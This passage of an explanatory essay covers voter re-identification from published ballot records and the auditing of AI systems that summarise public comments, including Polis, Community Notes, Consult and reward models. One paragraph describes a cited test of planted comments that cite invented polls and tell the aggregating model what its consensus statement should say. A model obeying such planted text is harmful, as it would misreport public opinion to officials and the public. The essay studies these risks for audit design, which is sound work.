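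If each candidate *h* has a share *w*ₕ of the support, the expected number of exposed voters in a group of *N* voters is *N* × Σ *w*ₕ^*N*. In a 70–30 race, that is 0.28 for a group of ten and less than 0.01 for a group of 22, so nearly all the risk is in tiny groups.

In *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023) counted the voters in Maricopa County, Arizona, whose vote would have been exposed in at least one of about 60 contests in November 2020. A total of 2,089,563 people voted in the county that month.

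| What officials publish | Voters exposed | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Totals by precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
| Totals by precinct and voting method (the county's practice) | 1,088 | 0.05% |
| Every ballot record | 3,492 | 0.17% |

Another 2,798 voters had voted the same way as everyone else in their group except one person. Publishing every record would have let that person work out how all the others had voted.

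Provisional ballots and federal-only ballots, which Arizona gives to voters who haven't shown proof of citizenship, made up 0.6% of all ballots but 86% of those exposed. Among all other voters, the exposure rate was 0.02%. Kuriwaki and colleagues expect most counties to have a lower rate than Maricopa when they publish individual records, but they expect higher rates in primaries. In Maricopa's 2022 primary, voters were two to five times as likely to be exposed.

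The study argues that individual records expose no more than totals broken down by precinct, style and method would. This is true if the person looking knows nothing else about the voters, but someone who knows that a neighbor was the only Cedar supporter in a precinct can read the rest of that neighbor's ranking from the records. The study also excluded ranked contests and voters who deliberately reveal their own votes, so its 0.17% figure does not cover signatures.

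The best figure for how many ranked ballots can be traced to voters comes from New York City's June 2021 primary. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Researchers Unearth Voter Privacy Loophole in New York City Elections* (2021) reports that researchers matched 378 voters to their ballots, including every ranking. Before 2021, the city had combined districts that had very few voters, but it didn't that year. In *Glitch Reveals Ballot Choices of N.Y.C. Voters*, the New York Times named the mayor's son, Dante de Blasio, and a former deputy mayor among the 378.

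The researchers identified about 0.04% of the 1,013,427 voters New York City counted in that primary. They looked only for people who were the sole voter in their district. In Maricopa, 0.03% of voters were alone in their group, so the rate for ranked ballots was ordinary, but each match revealed more because it included the voter's rankings. New York still publishes ballot-level rankings, and FairVote's *New York City cast vote record* analyzes those from the 2025 Democratic primary for mayor.

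### Georgia's recoverable order

Records can also identify voters by revealing the order in which they voted. Some scanners made by Dominion, now called Liberty Vote, give each record a number that is supposed to hide this order. In 2022, researchers showed that anyone can recover the order from these numbers.

CITP Blog's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026) describes how Max Springer, a Princeton researcher who doesn't work on security, exploited this flaw after Georgia's May 2026 primary. He gave the 2022 research and the state's public records to a $20 AI coding agent, which recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots within hours. The early-voting lists and ballot records alone were enough to identify about 1% of the early in-person voters analyzed. With check-in records and scanner logs as well, the agent matched most of the 650 early voters in Heard County to a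 specific ballot.

The primary used ordinary ballots, but on a ranked ballot the same flaw would expose the voter's whole ranking. A software update reportedly fixes the flaw. *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026) reports that in August Georgia's election board rejected a rule that would have required the update before the November election. Instead, the state told counties to refer requests for certain records to its own office, which blacks out some information and withholds other documents. It also planned to reshuffle the records before releasing them.

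Marilyn Marks, who runs the Coalition for Good Governance, an election-transparency group, objects that this only limits who can trace the ballots. On November 13, Marks and two others sued to stop VotingWorks, which helps run Georgia's risk-limiting audit, from accepting more cast vote records. According to the coalition's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026), VotingWorks says it removes a ballot identifier, but the plaintiffs say the records often remain traceable. One of the plaintiffs, Jeanne Dufort, also wants to use cast vote records to check the November results. Georgia's audit compares hand counts with batch subtotals, so in principle counties could send only the subtotals.

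### Why public checking and secrecy conflict

The conflict over ranked ballots depends on four premises:

1. Outsiders can rerun an instant runoff with many candidates only if they have the full rankings.
2. Outsiders who rerun counts catch errors that officials miss.
3. Published rankings can prove how people voted.
4. Voters must not have such proof.

If all four are true, officials have to give up either some public checking or some secrecy.

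Instant-runoff voting needs full rankings because it isn't summable. Pairwise rules largely avoid the secrecy problem. A precinct with several hundred voters can publish its pairwise matrix, and an order of minor candidates assigned to a voter can't be picked out from the sums.

There is good evidence that outside checks work. Outsiders used ballot data to find the Oakland error. In 2008, a project in Humboldt County, California, rescanned and published ballots and found that the official software had silently dropped a whole batch. In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, telling polling-station managers that someone would photograph and publish their tallies substantially reduced manipulation. However, the Afghan result supports publishing local totals, which expose very few people, rather than individual ballots.

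Whether a ranking can prove how someone voted depends on the number of candidates, the number of places on the ballot and the size of the groups. Alaska's four-candidate general elections allow only 64 rankings, too few for a ranking to reliably identify a voter's ballot, so Alaska can publish its records with little risk of this kind.

A published ranking gives a vote buyer better proof than a photograph does, because a voter can photograph a ballot and then ask for a new one, whereas the published record shows what she finally cast. A buyer can also search a file for thousands of rankings without meeting the sellers again. Still, there are fair reasons to think the risk is small. Kuriwaki and colleagues consider re-identification more pressing, since buying votes is already a crime and many states let voters post photographs of their marked ballots. Gabriel Sterling of the Georgia secretary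 of state's office told Brumback that mail ballots would be an easier target for vote buyers.

Comparison audits add to the conflict because they need a record for every ballot. Xia and Conitzer noticed a similar trade-off in their work on short summaries of votes. Once officials have a summary, they can throw away the details, which lowers the risk that outsiders learn how someone voted. In a footnote, Xia and Conitzer add that this may make the winner harder to verify later, and so requires a great deal of trust. Officials who use paper ballots can instead keep them and decide what to publish and what to show only to auditors.

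### What each remedy protects

| Remedy | Hides voters in small groups | Stops signature rankings | Lets outsiders rerun the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging small groups | Yes, if the threshold is high enough | No | Yes, unless officials delete votes |
| Allowing fewer rankings | No | Partly | Yes |
| Publishing only round totals | Not in tiny precincts | Mostly | No |
| SOBA | Mostly | Only across contests | Yes |
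| Auditing without ballot records | Yes | Yes, except on ballots that observers see | No |

**Merging small groups** is the best first step, because small groups caused the New York breach and merging them has few drawbacks. In Maricopa, merging groups of five or fewer voters would have removed 65% of the exposure. Removing all of it would have required a threshold of 31 and affected more than 11,000 ballots that weren't at risk. Officials could do better by relabeling the rare ballots, for example by listing provisional ballots as ordinary in-person ones.

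What officials remove affects both ballot secrecy and whether others can reliably rerun the count. Germany merges any precinct with fewer than 50 votes with another, which keeps every vote in the count. Many Colorado counties instead delete the choices from records in groups of fewer than ten. Alameda County's *Statement of Votes Cast* (2023) printed asterisks in place of the votes from a precinct with one ballot in an Oakland school board race. If officials hide only one group but publish the overall totals, anyone can recover its votes by subtraction. Deleting choices from ballot-level records also makes a rerun of the count unreliable, because a few missing rankings can change who is eliminated.

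North Carolina adds random numbers to some of its local results and warns that they may show the wrong winner, which defeats the purpose of publishing them.

Merging barely affects signatures, because the rankings stay in the file. Removing precinct labels would help when voters can rank only a few candidates, but outsiders could no longer compare the first choices with the tapes posted at each precinct.

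Limiting voters to three rankings reduces the number of possible ballots with ten candidates to 820. In a precinct of 500 voters, more than half of these would still go unused even if every ballot were equally likely. The outcome can be checked just as well, but voters can express fewer preferences, and the limit can change who wins.

A milder version is to leave skipped places out of the published records. For San Francisco's 2019 mayoral race, this would have cut the number of possible ballots from 13,326 to 1,956. Williams and colleagues find it particularly promising where skipped places don't affect the count. But the Oakland error involved skipped places. If the records left them out, outsiders would have to trust the program that closed the gaps, and they could not see why their winner differed from the official one.

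**Publishing only round totals.** Round totals show only how many ballots count for each remaining candidate, so most of a signature stays hidden. Outsiders can check the sums and the eliminations, but not whether officials transferred the ballots correctly. In the earlier 21-ballot example, the wrong setting gives first-round totals of 8, 6 and 5 and a final of 13 to 6, which are consistent with each other but elect the wrong candidate.

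The full instant-runoff table would let outsiders rerun the count, but it protects ballot secrecy less than its form suggests. By subtracting entries, anyone could work out how many voters ranked a candidate above a given set of rivals and no others. A voter who followed an order assigned by a vote buyer would add one to a predictable count for each place on the ballot, and the buyer could look for that pattern in a small precinct with many candidates.

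**Committing to records and opening a few.** SOBA (secrecy-preserving observable ballot-level audit) publishes a separate file for each contest, so nobody can reassemble a whole ballot. Each entry contains a voter's choice and a code computed from the ballot's identifier and a secret random number. The code hides which ballot the entry came from but prevents officials from later claiming that it came from a different one.

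Anyone can rerun each contest from its file. Auditors then draw ballots at random, and officials reveal the secret numbers for each one. Observers recompute the codes, find the matching entries and compare them with the paper. If an entry is missing, the audit treats it as a vote for the reported winner, so officials can't gain by leaving one out. At a 5% risk limit and a diluted margin of 1%, the first sample is 836 ballots. Ballots that aren't drawn stay unlinked if the audit confirms the result.

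This protects against pattern voting across contests and keeps a comparison audit possible. It doesn't prevent pattern voting within a ranked contest, because that contest's file would still contain each full ranking. Officials could also hide the rankings behind codes, but the public would then need a cryptographic proof of the tally, such as the ones tally-hiding systems produce.

**Auditing without ballot records.** Ballot-polling audits, including AWAIRE for instant runoffs, don't need a ballot file. A vote buyer could watch the audit, but a sample of 600 from 125,000 ballots has only about a 0.5% chance of including any particular ballot. In Oakland's school board race, a polling audit with a 5% risk limit would have had at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, provided the auditors applied the right rule for blanks. The audit would not have shown that a wrong setting caused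 the error, and without a ballot file, outsiders could not have found the error on their own.

Without ballot records, audits of close contests need far larger samples, and some will end in a full hand count, where observers may see every ranking. Officials could exclude the public from the count, but Benaloh and colleagues ask why anyone should then trust it.

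## What AI systems that summarise public input leave open to checking

An AI aggregator turns many people's comments, votes or ratings into one summary, ranking or decision. Some do little more than add up votes, and outsiders can check them much as they would check precinct totals. Others use a language model to sort the comments or write the summary, which often makes it unclear what a correct result would be.

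### Three kinds of error

Suppose 100 residents comment on a plan to keep a park open later. Sixty support it, thirty oppose it, and ten would accept it if the city dealt with the noise. The summary could contain several kinds of error:

- Counting: the software loses a file of 20 comments.
- Classification: it files the ten conditional comments under "support".
- Wording: the labels and counts are right, but the summary says "residents want longer hours" and never mentions noise.

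Anyone who has the comments and their labels can find a counting error by recounting the labels. A classification error is like a scanner misreading a ballot, except that careful readers may disagree about what a comment means. Errors in the summary's wording have no real counterpart in an election, because an election result is just a name.

### What each system publishes

The table covers six kinds of aggregator. Polis, an open-source survey tool, collects people's votes on one another's short statements and groups people who vote alike. Sensemaker, from Google's Jigsaw unit, uses a language model to sort and summarize such statements. Community Notes, on the social network X, adds a note to a misleading post if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Consult sorts responses to UK government consultations by theme. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a group might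 endorse. The last row covers chatbots trained on people's comparisons of possible answers.

| System | Are the inputs public? | Is the rule public? | Can an outsider rerun it? | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | If the host releases them | Yes | Yes, with the votes | For vote totals, not for the groups |
| Sensemaker | If the host releases them | The code is, the language model isn't | Yes, but topics and wording may change | For the vote totals it cites |
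| Community Notes | Yes | Yes | Yes, almost exactly | For a note's score, not for its truth |
| Consult | Not normally | The code is, the language model isn't | Not without the responses | Only human labels, which vary |
| Habermas Machine | For the research trials | In outline, without the trained models | Only with substitute models | Participants can say whether they agree |
| Chatbot trained on comparisons | Usually not | In outline | No | Only in an idealized case |

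### Votes on statements

Polis counts how many people agree with each statement, and these counts are as summable as approval votes. It also sorts participants into opinion groups, which are harder to check. To form the groups, it places participants on a map according to the main patterns in their votes and then runs a standard method called k-means. This method picks a center for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps. Different starting centers can lead to different groups, and no single grouping is the correct one.

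The choice of groups matters because Polis scores consensus by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees (with a small correction for groups with few votes). Suppose 70 of 100 people agree with a statement. If the people are split into two groups of 50, and 35 in each group agree, the score is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the groups have 60 and 40 members, and everyone in the first agrees but only ten in the second do, the score is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Anyone with the votes and the code can repeat the calculation, but it can't be done from the total of 70 alone.

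In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to vote on about 4,000 statements about the area's future. They cast over a million votes, about 3% of those possible, so each agreement rate reflects the people who happened to see that statement. Sensemaker then used a language model to sort the statements into topics and summarize them. Its summaries cite the statements behind each claim, so a reader can look up the votes and spot an unsupported claim, but following the citations won't reveal a view that the summary left out.

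In an earlier project, in 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements in Polis. Staff merged the popular statements into a list of principles, and Anthropic trained a small model on the list. Outsiders could recount the votes, but merging the statements took editorial judgment, and a recount wouldn't show how well the model learned the principles.

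### Rerunning Community Notes

Community Notes comes closest to an election with published cast vote records. X releases the code and the data so that anyone can audit the system. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* gives the central formula, in which the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u* is

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

- *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
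- *i*ᵤ is the same tendency in this particular user.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale of opinion, which often resembles left and right.
- *i*ₙ is the support for the note that those positions don't explain.

The program chooses all these numbers together to fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. A note appears on the post only if its *i*ₙ is high.

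Suppose two notes are rated by the same 100 people, 90 of whom are at +1 on the scale and 10 at −1. All 90 on the larger side find the first note helpful, and nobody on the other side does. The second note gets support from 80% of each side. The first note has more helpful ratings, 90 to 80. But if we ignore *μ*, *i*ᵤ and the penalty, *i*ₙ is the average of the two sides' support, which is 0.5 for the first note and 0.8 for the second.

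A note's score depends on its own ratings and on the raters' positions, which depend on how they rated everything else. New ratings on other notes can therefore change whether this one appears. As with an instant runoff, an outsider needs the whole file to check the result.

Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, downloaded 1.79 million notes and 149.6 million ratings, reran the program, and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. Only about 10% of notes ever get enough support to appear, but even if all the mismatches involved notes that X displayed, the match rate for those would be about 97%. X doesn't publish the "writing impact" score that helps determine who counts as a top writer, so that figure was missing. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) used the public data and code to reconstruct raters' positions week by week, and studied what happened to contributors with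 minority views after X started scoring people's ratings.

Rerunning X's scoring program checks the arithmetic but can't show whether the raters are independent people. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report on a pro-Conservative influence operation within Community Notes. Indicator has also reported that eight bots write half of the notes, and DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that X itself runs the six most prolific AI writers. A note still needs support from raters with different perspectives, but a rerun doesn't reveal how X's bots choose which posts to correct.

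A public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, objects that outsiders cannot verify how many people contribute to Meta's or TikTok's notes program because neither company releases comparable data.

### Sorting consultation responses

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive over 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built Consult to sort the responses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described the process in May 2025. A language model proposes themes from batches of responses, merges duplicates and rewords the themes neutrally. Officials can edit the list of themes before the model assigns them to each response and gives a reason.

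The code is public, but departments give the responses to the developers under private agreements, so outsiders normally can't rerun an analysis. DSIT said the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o and acknowledged that the model's decisions are opaque. It also said lawyers were still working out how to use AI while making sure officials properly read and consider every response.

The main appeal of these systems is speed. According to Think Digital Partners (2025), Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In a later evaluation, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response. At that pace, 22 hours would cover about 4,200 responses, or 8% of the total.

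The most detailed evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covers a consultation on disability benefits in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions. It measures agreement between Consult and the reviewers with the F1 score, which is 1 if two sets of themes match exactly and falls with each missing or extra theme. If a reviewer picks themes A, B and C and Consult picks only A and B, the score is 0.8.

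| Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

The evaluation concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process, because reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other. But the design makes this pattern likely even if Consult is mediocre, because reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with. Suppose two reviewers each change a random 20% of Consult's answers and never make the same change. Each then matches Consult 80% of the time, but they match each other only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), because a change by either one breaks the match. These numbers would be the same whether Consult's themes were excellent or the reviewers were careless.

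Think Digital Partners reports similar figures for the water review, with 83% agreement between Consult and human analysts and 55% between two human teams. If those analysts also started from Consult's themes, the comparison has the same flaw.

An earlier, much smaller test described by DSIT is more informative. Two policy advisors each labeled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague supplied the reference answers. Consult matched the senior colleague's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the advisors. Partly correct answers counted as wrong, and Consult may have improved since. The advisors also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response, on 29 of their 1,200 responses, while Consult made none. Software may therefore reduce counting errors even where it classifies less accurately than people.

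Answers that came through a campaign website were more difficult. When two people reviewed each answer, Consult's F1 scores against them were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' score against each other was about 0.48. In a second phase with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored about 0.86. A jump that large suggests the score depends heavily on how the review is set up.

The evaluation also rightly tested whether the disagreements would change the findings, much as an election audit can check the winner instead of the exact totals. After reviewers made corrections, the common themes moved by an average of half a place in the rankings, and only 4 of 140 moved by more than two places. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026), on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, likewise found nearly identical rankings despite a lower F1 score of 0.76.

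But rankings provide little information about rare views, and the benefits evaluation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. Reviewers added 19,047 themes to responses and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes much more often than it assigned them wrongly. They also marked 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200, as raising a point that wasn't on the list of themes. The evaluation presents this as reassurance that the list was nearly complete, but some of those answers could share an objection that the published results would not show.

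Use of these tools is growing anyway. The government's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), says demand exceeds capacity and all departments should have access in 2027. The Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, has developed a separate tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI.

### Whose opinions a summary leaves out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports the largest experiment on summaries covered here. The researchers collected 300 written opinions on each of ten questions about technology and public policy, and five language models summarized samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion and rated a summary on several qualities, including how well it represented what they had written. The researchers trained a small judge model on the ratings and used it to score summaries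 by 18 language models.

The models differed little, with average scores from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not after that. This is discouraging for consultations with 50,000 responses, although newer models may do better.

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and compared how well the summaries represented people in the minority and everyone else. They defined the minority in two ways.

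| Who counts as the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on how AI changes life |
|---|---|---|
| People who think most Americans disagree with them | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People whose answers software finds unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

For randomly chosen groups, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority doesn't explain the result. The two definitions covered mostly different people. Many in the first group were unsure, and their answers resembled everyone else's. The second group included someone who used AI to help brew kombucha.

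A gap of 0.08 is substantial, since the best and worst models differed by only about 0.05 to 0.1 in how well they represented opinions. But the evidence depends on the judge model, whose scores correlated only about 0.48 with people's own ratings. The same gap would appear if the judge were worse at recognizing unusual opinions that a summary does include. The random groups don't rule this out. Checking it would require people with minority opinions to read and rate the summaries.

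The experiment also doesn't separate classification from wording, because the models go straight from opinions to a summary. In Consult, an official can open a theme and see which responses are in it, but a summary written in one step has no such list. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and contest how it represents them.

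The Habermas Machine gives participants some of that power. In trials that DeepMind researchers published in 2024, small groups wrote opinions on a political question. One model drafted group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The Schulze rule, the pairwise method mentioned earlier, then selected a winning statement from those predicted rankings. Participants criticized the statement and received a revised version. They preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time.

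An outsider with the predicted rankings could easily repeat the Schulze count. But the participants didn't cast those rankings themselves, and if the predictions are wrong, even a perfect count can pick a statement that the group dislikes. The remedy is to ask the participants, which is easy in a small group, but in a consultation with 50,000 respondents, most would never read the draft.

### A chatbot trained on people's comparisons

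Developers also combine many people's judgments when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Developers usually train the reward model without information about who made each choice, so it combines conflicting preferences into one score.

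Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method combines them in the same way as the Borda count. The method assumes that answer *y* beats answer *z* with probability σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where *r* is the reward and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)). Training looks for the rewards that make people's actual choices most likely. With the best rewards, every answer *y* satisfies

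sum over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = sum over *z* of the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*.

The right side is *y*'s Borda score divided by the number of people. If we also count half a win for each answer against itself, the left side is an increasing function of *y*'s reward, and this function is the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

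The eleven ballots for Ash, Birch and Cedar show how this works if we treat the candidates as three possible answers. Their Borda scores were 10, 13 and 10. The best fit gives Ash and Cedar a reward of 0 and Birch a reward of ln(13/9), or about 0.37. The model predicts that Birch will beat each rival 59% of the time. The true figures are 55% against Ash and 64% against Cedar. The model also predicts a tie between Ash and Cedar, although Cedar beats Ash by 6 to 5.

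The proof depends on several assumptions:

- There are so many comparisons that the shares are exact.
- The pairs come at random from a fixed set of answers.
- The reward model can give each answer any score, whatever it gives the others.
- A best fit exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues ensure this with a small penalty on large rewards.

Even then, the result depends on which answers people compare. Suppose three people rank the answers a-b-c and two rank them b-c-a. Answer *b* wins with 7 Borda points to *a*'s 6, although three of the five people prefer *a* to *b*. Without *c*, *a* would have won. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, which can shift the rewards in a similar way.

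A routine step in preparing the data can also change the rule. When people disagree about which of two answers is better, developers often record only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the training then follows the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins, and *a* wins here. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as in a Borda election. If the three people who favor *a* claimed to like *b* least, *b* would fall to 4 points and *a* would win with 6.

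Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention these grants less, which greatly harms the few students who need them.

In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. They also trained reward models on real comparisons, some judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained on helpfulness alone and 4% for the one trained on harmlessness alone. This shows that pooling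 different standards affects what a model learns, but the experiment didn't test whether a large reward model follows the Borda count.

The Borda count is summable, so if everyone compared the same fixed set of answers, separate offices could publish their pairwise totals and anyone could add them up. A real reward model must also score many answers that nobody has compared, by generalizing from similar ones. In the idealized case, training then multiplies the original chatbot's probability of giving each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, so an answer that was unlikely at first may stay unlikely despite a high score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the probability of the Borda winner approaches 1 only as developers lift the limit on how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. Someone who added up all the comparisons would know how an ideal reward model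 ranks the compared answers, but not whether the finished chatbot follows that ranking.

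## What an audit of an AI aggregator would need

Election audits depend on a complete set of ballots, a list of eligible voters, a definite result, a sample that nobody could predict, and a hand count that can overturn the result. An audit of an AI aggregator would need an equivalent of each. The equivalents suggested here are inferences from election practice, not an established standard.

Suppose a government asks for comments on a proposal and receives two million. An AI system labels each one "for" or "against" and reports 56% for and 44% against.

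### Carrying over the five requirements

The record of inputs is the easiest part of an election audit to copy. The agency can number the comments and publish a hash of the file before the AI system runs, so that nobody can change a comment afterward without detection. The hash doesn't prove that the file was complete, so participants also need receipts that let them find their own comments in the list, as in an end-to-end verifiable election. Comments are harder to keep secret than ballots, because a comment may describe the writer's illness or employer. The agency could publish a code for each comment instead of its text and, as in SOBA, reveal only the comments that auditors sample.

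Fake participants are a bigger problem, because a consultation that accepts comments from anyone has no poll book. In the example, fake comments in favor could account for the entire lead of 240,000, and an audit of the labels would not detect them.

An agency has to say how it will count duplicate comments before it counts them. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of rulemaking at the US Environmental Protection Agency, found that about a third of the relevant comments belonged to clusters of near-identical form letters. Unlike identical ballots, which are separate votes, identical letters could come from different people or from one campaign's software. Even if every sender is real, the agency still has to decide whether it is counting people or arguments.

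Unlike a ballot, a free-text comment can also be written to manipulate the model that aggregates it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests planted comments that cite invented polls showing overwhelming support and say that the consensus statement should reflect it. A model might obey these comments, while human readers in an audit would record each as one comment in favor.

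The result has to be precise enough that an audit could show it to be wrong. "More comments support the proposal than oppose it" meets this standard only if there is a written rule for classifying comments such as "yes, if it costs less". Lindeman and Stark (2012) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* that audits and recounts both assume a correct interpretation of each ballot, under rules that officials set beforehand. Election law supplies such rules for stray marks, but an agency would have to write its own for every consultation.

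Random sampling would work almost as it does in an election audit. The agency commits to its labels, and then people roll dice in public to choose which comments to check. Because the agency can easily run an AI system many times with different instructions, it may be tempted to publish the result it likes best. This doesn't raise the risk limit if the agency chooses before the dice are rolled, since the audit tests whichever labels it published. Relabeling comments after seeing the sample would defeat the audit.

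A full hand count is the hardest requirement to meet. At 19 seconds per comment, the median pace in the evaluation of Consult, reading two million comments would take one person about 10,600 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Unlike election officials, though, an agency running a consultation can withdraw its claim if the sample doesn't confirm the majority, and report that the comments show no clear majority. A false claim would still have at most a 5% chance of passing, as long as the agency has committed to withdrawing it when the audit fails.

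### Two million comments, a few hundred readings

In a polling audit, each comment in favor multiplies the running score by 1.12 and each comment against multiplies it by 0.88. At a 5% risk limit, people would have to read about 420 random comments if the reported shares are right. A comparison audit, which checks the agency's published labels, needs about 50 comments if people find no errors.

As in an election, the sample size depends on the margin rather than the total number of comments, so a consultation with 20,000 comments instead of two million would need the same samples if the split were the same. With a split of 51% to 49%, the polling audit would need about 15,000 comments and the comparison audit about 310.

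The cheaper design may still be possible when an agency publishes only percentages. Lindeman and Stark describe a "transitive" audit in Merced County, California, in 2011. The county's voting system couldn't report how it had read individual ballots, so a graduate student's software read images of all 7,120. The software found the same winners, and the auditors posted its readings before drawing the sample. All 198 sampled ballots matched those readings, which confirmed the official winners at a 10% risk limit. An outsider with access to the comments could do the same by labeling them with another model, publishing those labels and auditing them.

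*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) applies risk-limiting methods to financial transactions, using an AI system's predictions to decide which ones people should examine. The accuracy of the predictions affects how much work people have to do but not the strength of the guarantee, because the evidence comes from what people find in the sampled records. This is the closest precedent for auditing comments, although a transaction usually has a correct value and a comment may not have a correct label.

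### When readers disagree on one comment in ten

Suppose two people reading the same comment disagree one time in ten. The policy advisors in Consult's early trial disagreed much more often, though they were sorting by theme, which is harder than telling support from opposition.

The mildest explanation is that readers make random slips. If each reader independently gets about 5.3% of comments wrong, two readers will disagree on 10%. These slips shrink the lead readers see from 12 points to about 10.7, so polling needs 520 comments instead of 420. The slips can't make a minority look like a majority, because they affect both sides at the same rate.

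The usual comparison rule performs much worse when readers make errors. Each time a reader marks a comment "against" and its published label is "for", the score falls to 4% of its previous value. Even if all the labels were correct, careless readers would cause this about once in every 34 comments, and the audit would probably end in a full count. Auditors who expect these errors can replace the 2.08 in the formula with about 3.2, so that each mismatch lowers the score less. They would then need about 150 comments.

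Disagreement may instead come from the comments themselves. Suppose 10% are too vague to settle, and the AI system labeled half of them "for" and half "against". A cautious audit would give each sampled comment to two readers and count every disagreement against the proposal. Clear support then falls to 51%.

| Treatment of disagreement | Polling | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Readers always agree, and the labels are right | 420 | 50 |
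| Readers make random slips, and the rule allows for them | 520 | 150 |
| Two readers per comment, with every disagreement counted against the proposal | 15,000 | 3,200 |

If the system had labeled more than six in ten of the vague comments "for", this strict reading would reverse the result. A larger sample can't fix that, because the winner depends on how the agency decides to count vague comments. This problem is rare in elections because few ballots are ambiguous.

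*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) aims instead to control the error rate of the labels. People check some of the AI's labels and correct the ones they disagree with. One test sorted texts by whether they supported the view that climate change is a serious concern. A low error rate confirms a majority only if the lead is wide enough. At 56% to 44%, errors in fewer than 6% of the labels can't change the winner, but at 52% to 48%, errors in just over 2% could.

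### Claims that a written summary could fail

A free-text summary has no winner and no margin, so auditors have nothing definite to check against a random sample. "Residents broadly welcome the plan but have concerns" could describe almost any set of comments. An agency could make its summary auditable by publishing specific claims about it. Auditors would test these claims as they test assertions in an instant-runoff audit, though no set of claims can prove that a summary is the right one.

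One such claim is that the summary covers the main point of more than 95% of comments. People read random comments and look for each one's main point in the summary. If the summary omits the main points of at least 5% of comments, the chance that 59 random comments are all covered is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if all 59 are covered, the claim is confirmed at a 5% risk limit.

"No view held by more than 5% is missing" is a weaker claim, because many rare points can add up to 5% without any of them being common, and it needs a slightly different test. If each comment has one main point, at most 20 views can each have a share of 5% or more, and a random sample of 117 comments has at least a 95% chance of including all of them. The agency can then add any missing view to the summary without working out exactly how common it is. In this consultation, 5% is 100,000 people. Finding a particular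 view that only 2,000 people hold would take about 3,000 comments.

Both tests depend on someone deciding whether the summary covers a comment. For example, it is unclear whether "Some raised practical issues" covers a complaint about noise. The people who wrote the comments are the best judges of what they meant, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* shows that researchers can ask them. But some won't answer, and if auditors cautiously count silence as "not covered", the 95% claim will fail whenever more than 5% of the sampled writers stay silent, however good the summary is.

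A summary made of participants' own statements allows a more exact claim. A summary of seven statements satisfies a standard called justified representation if, for every statement it leaves out, fewer than a seventh of all participants support that statement and none of the seven. Once the seven are public, each place can count the participants who fit this description for each omitted statement, and the local counts can be summed. Auditors could also test each count using a random sample, as they test assertions in an election audit.

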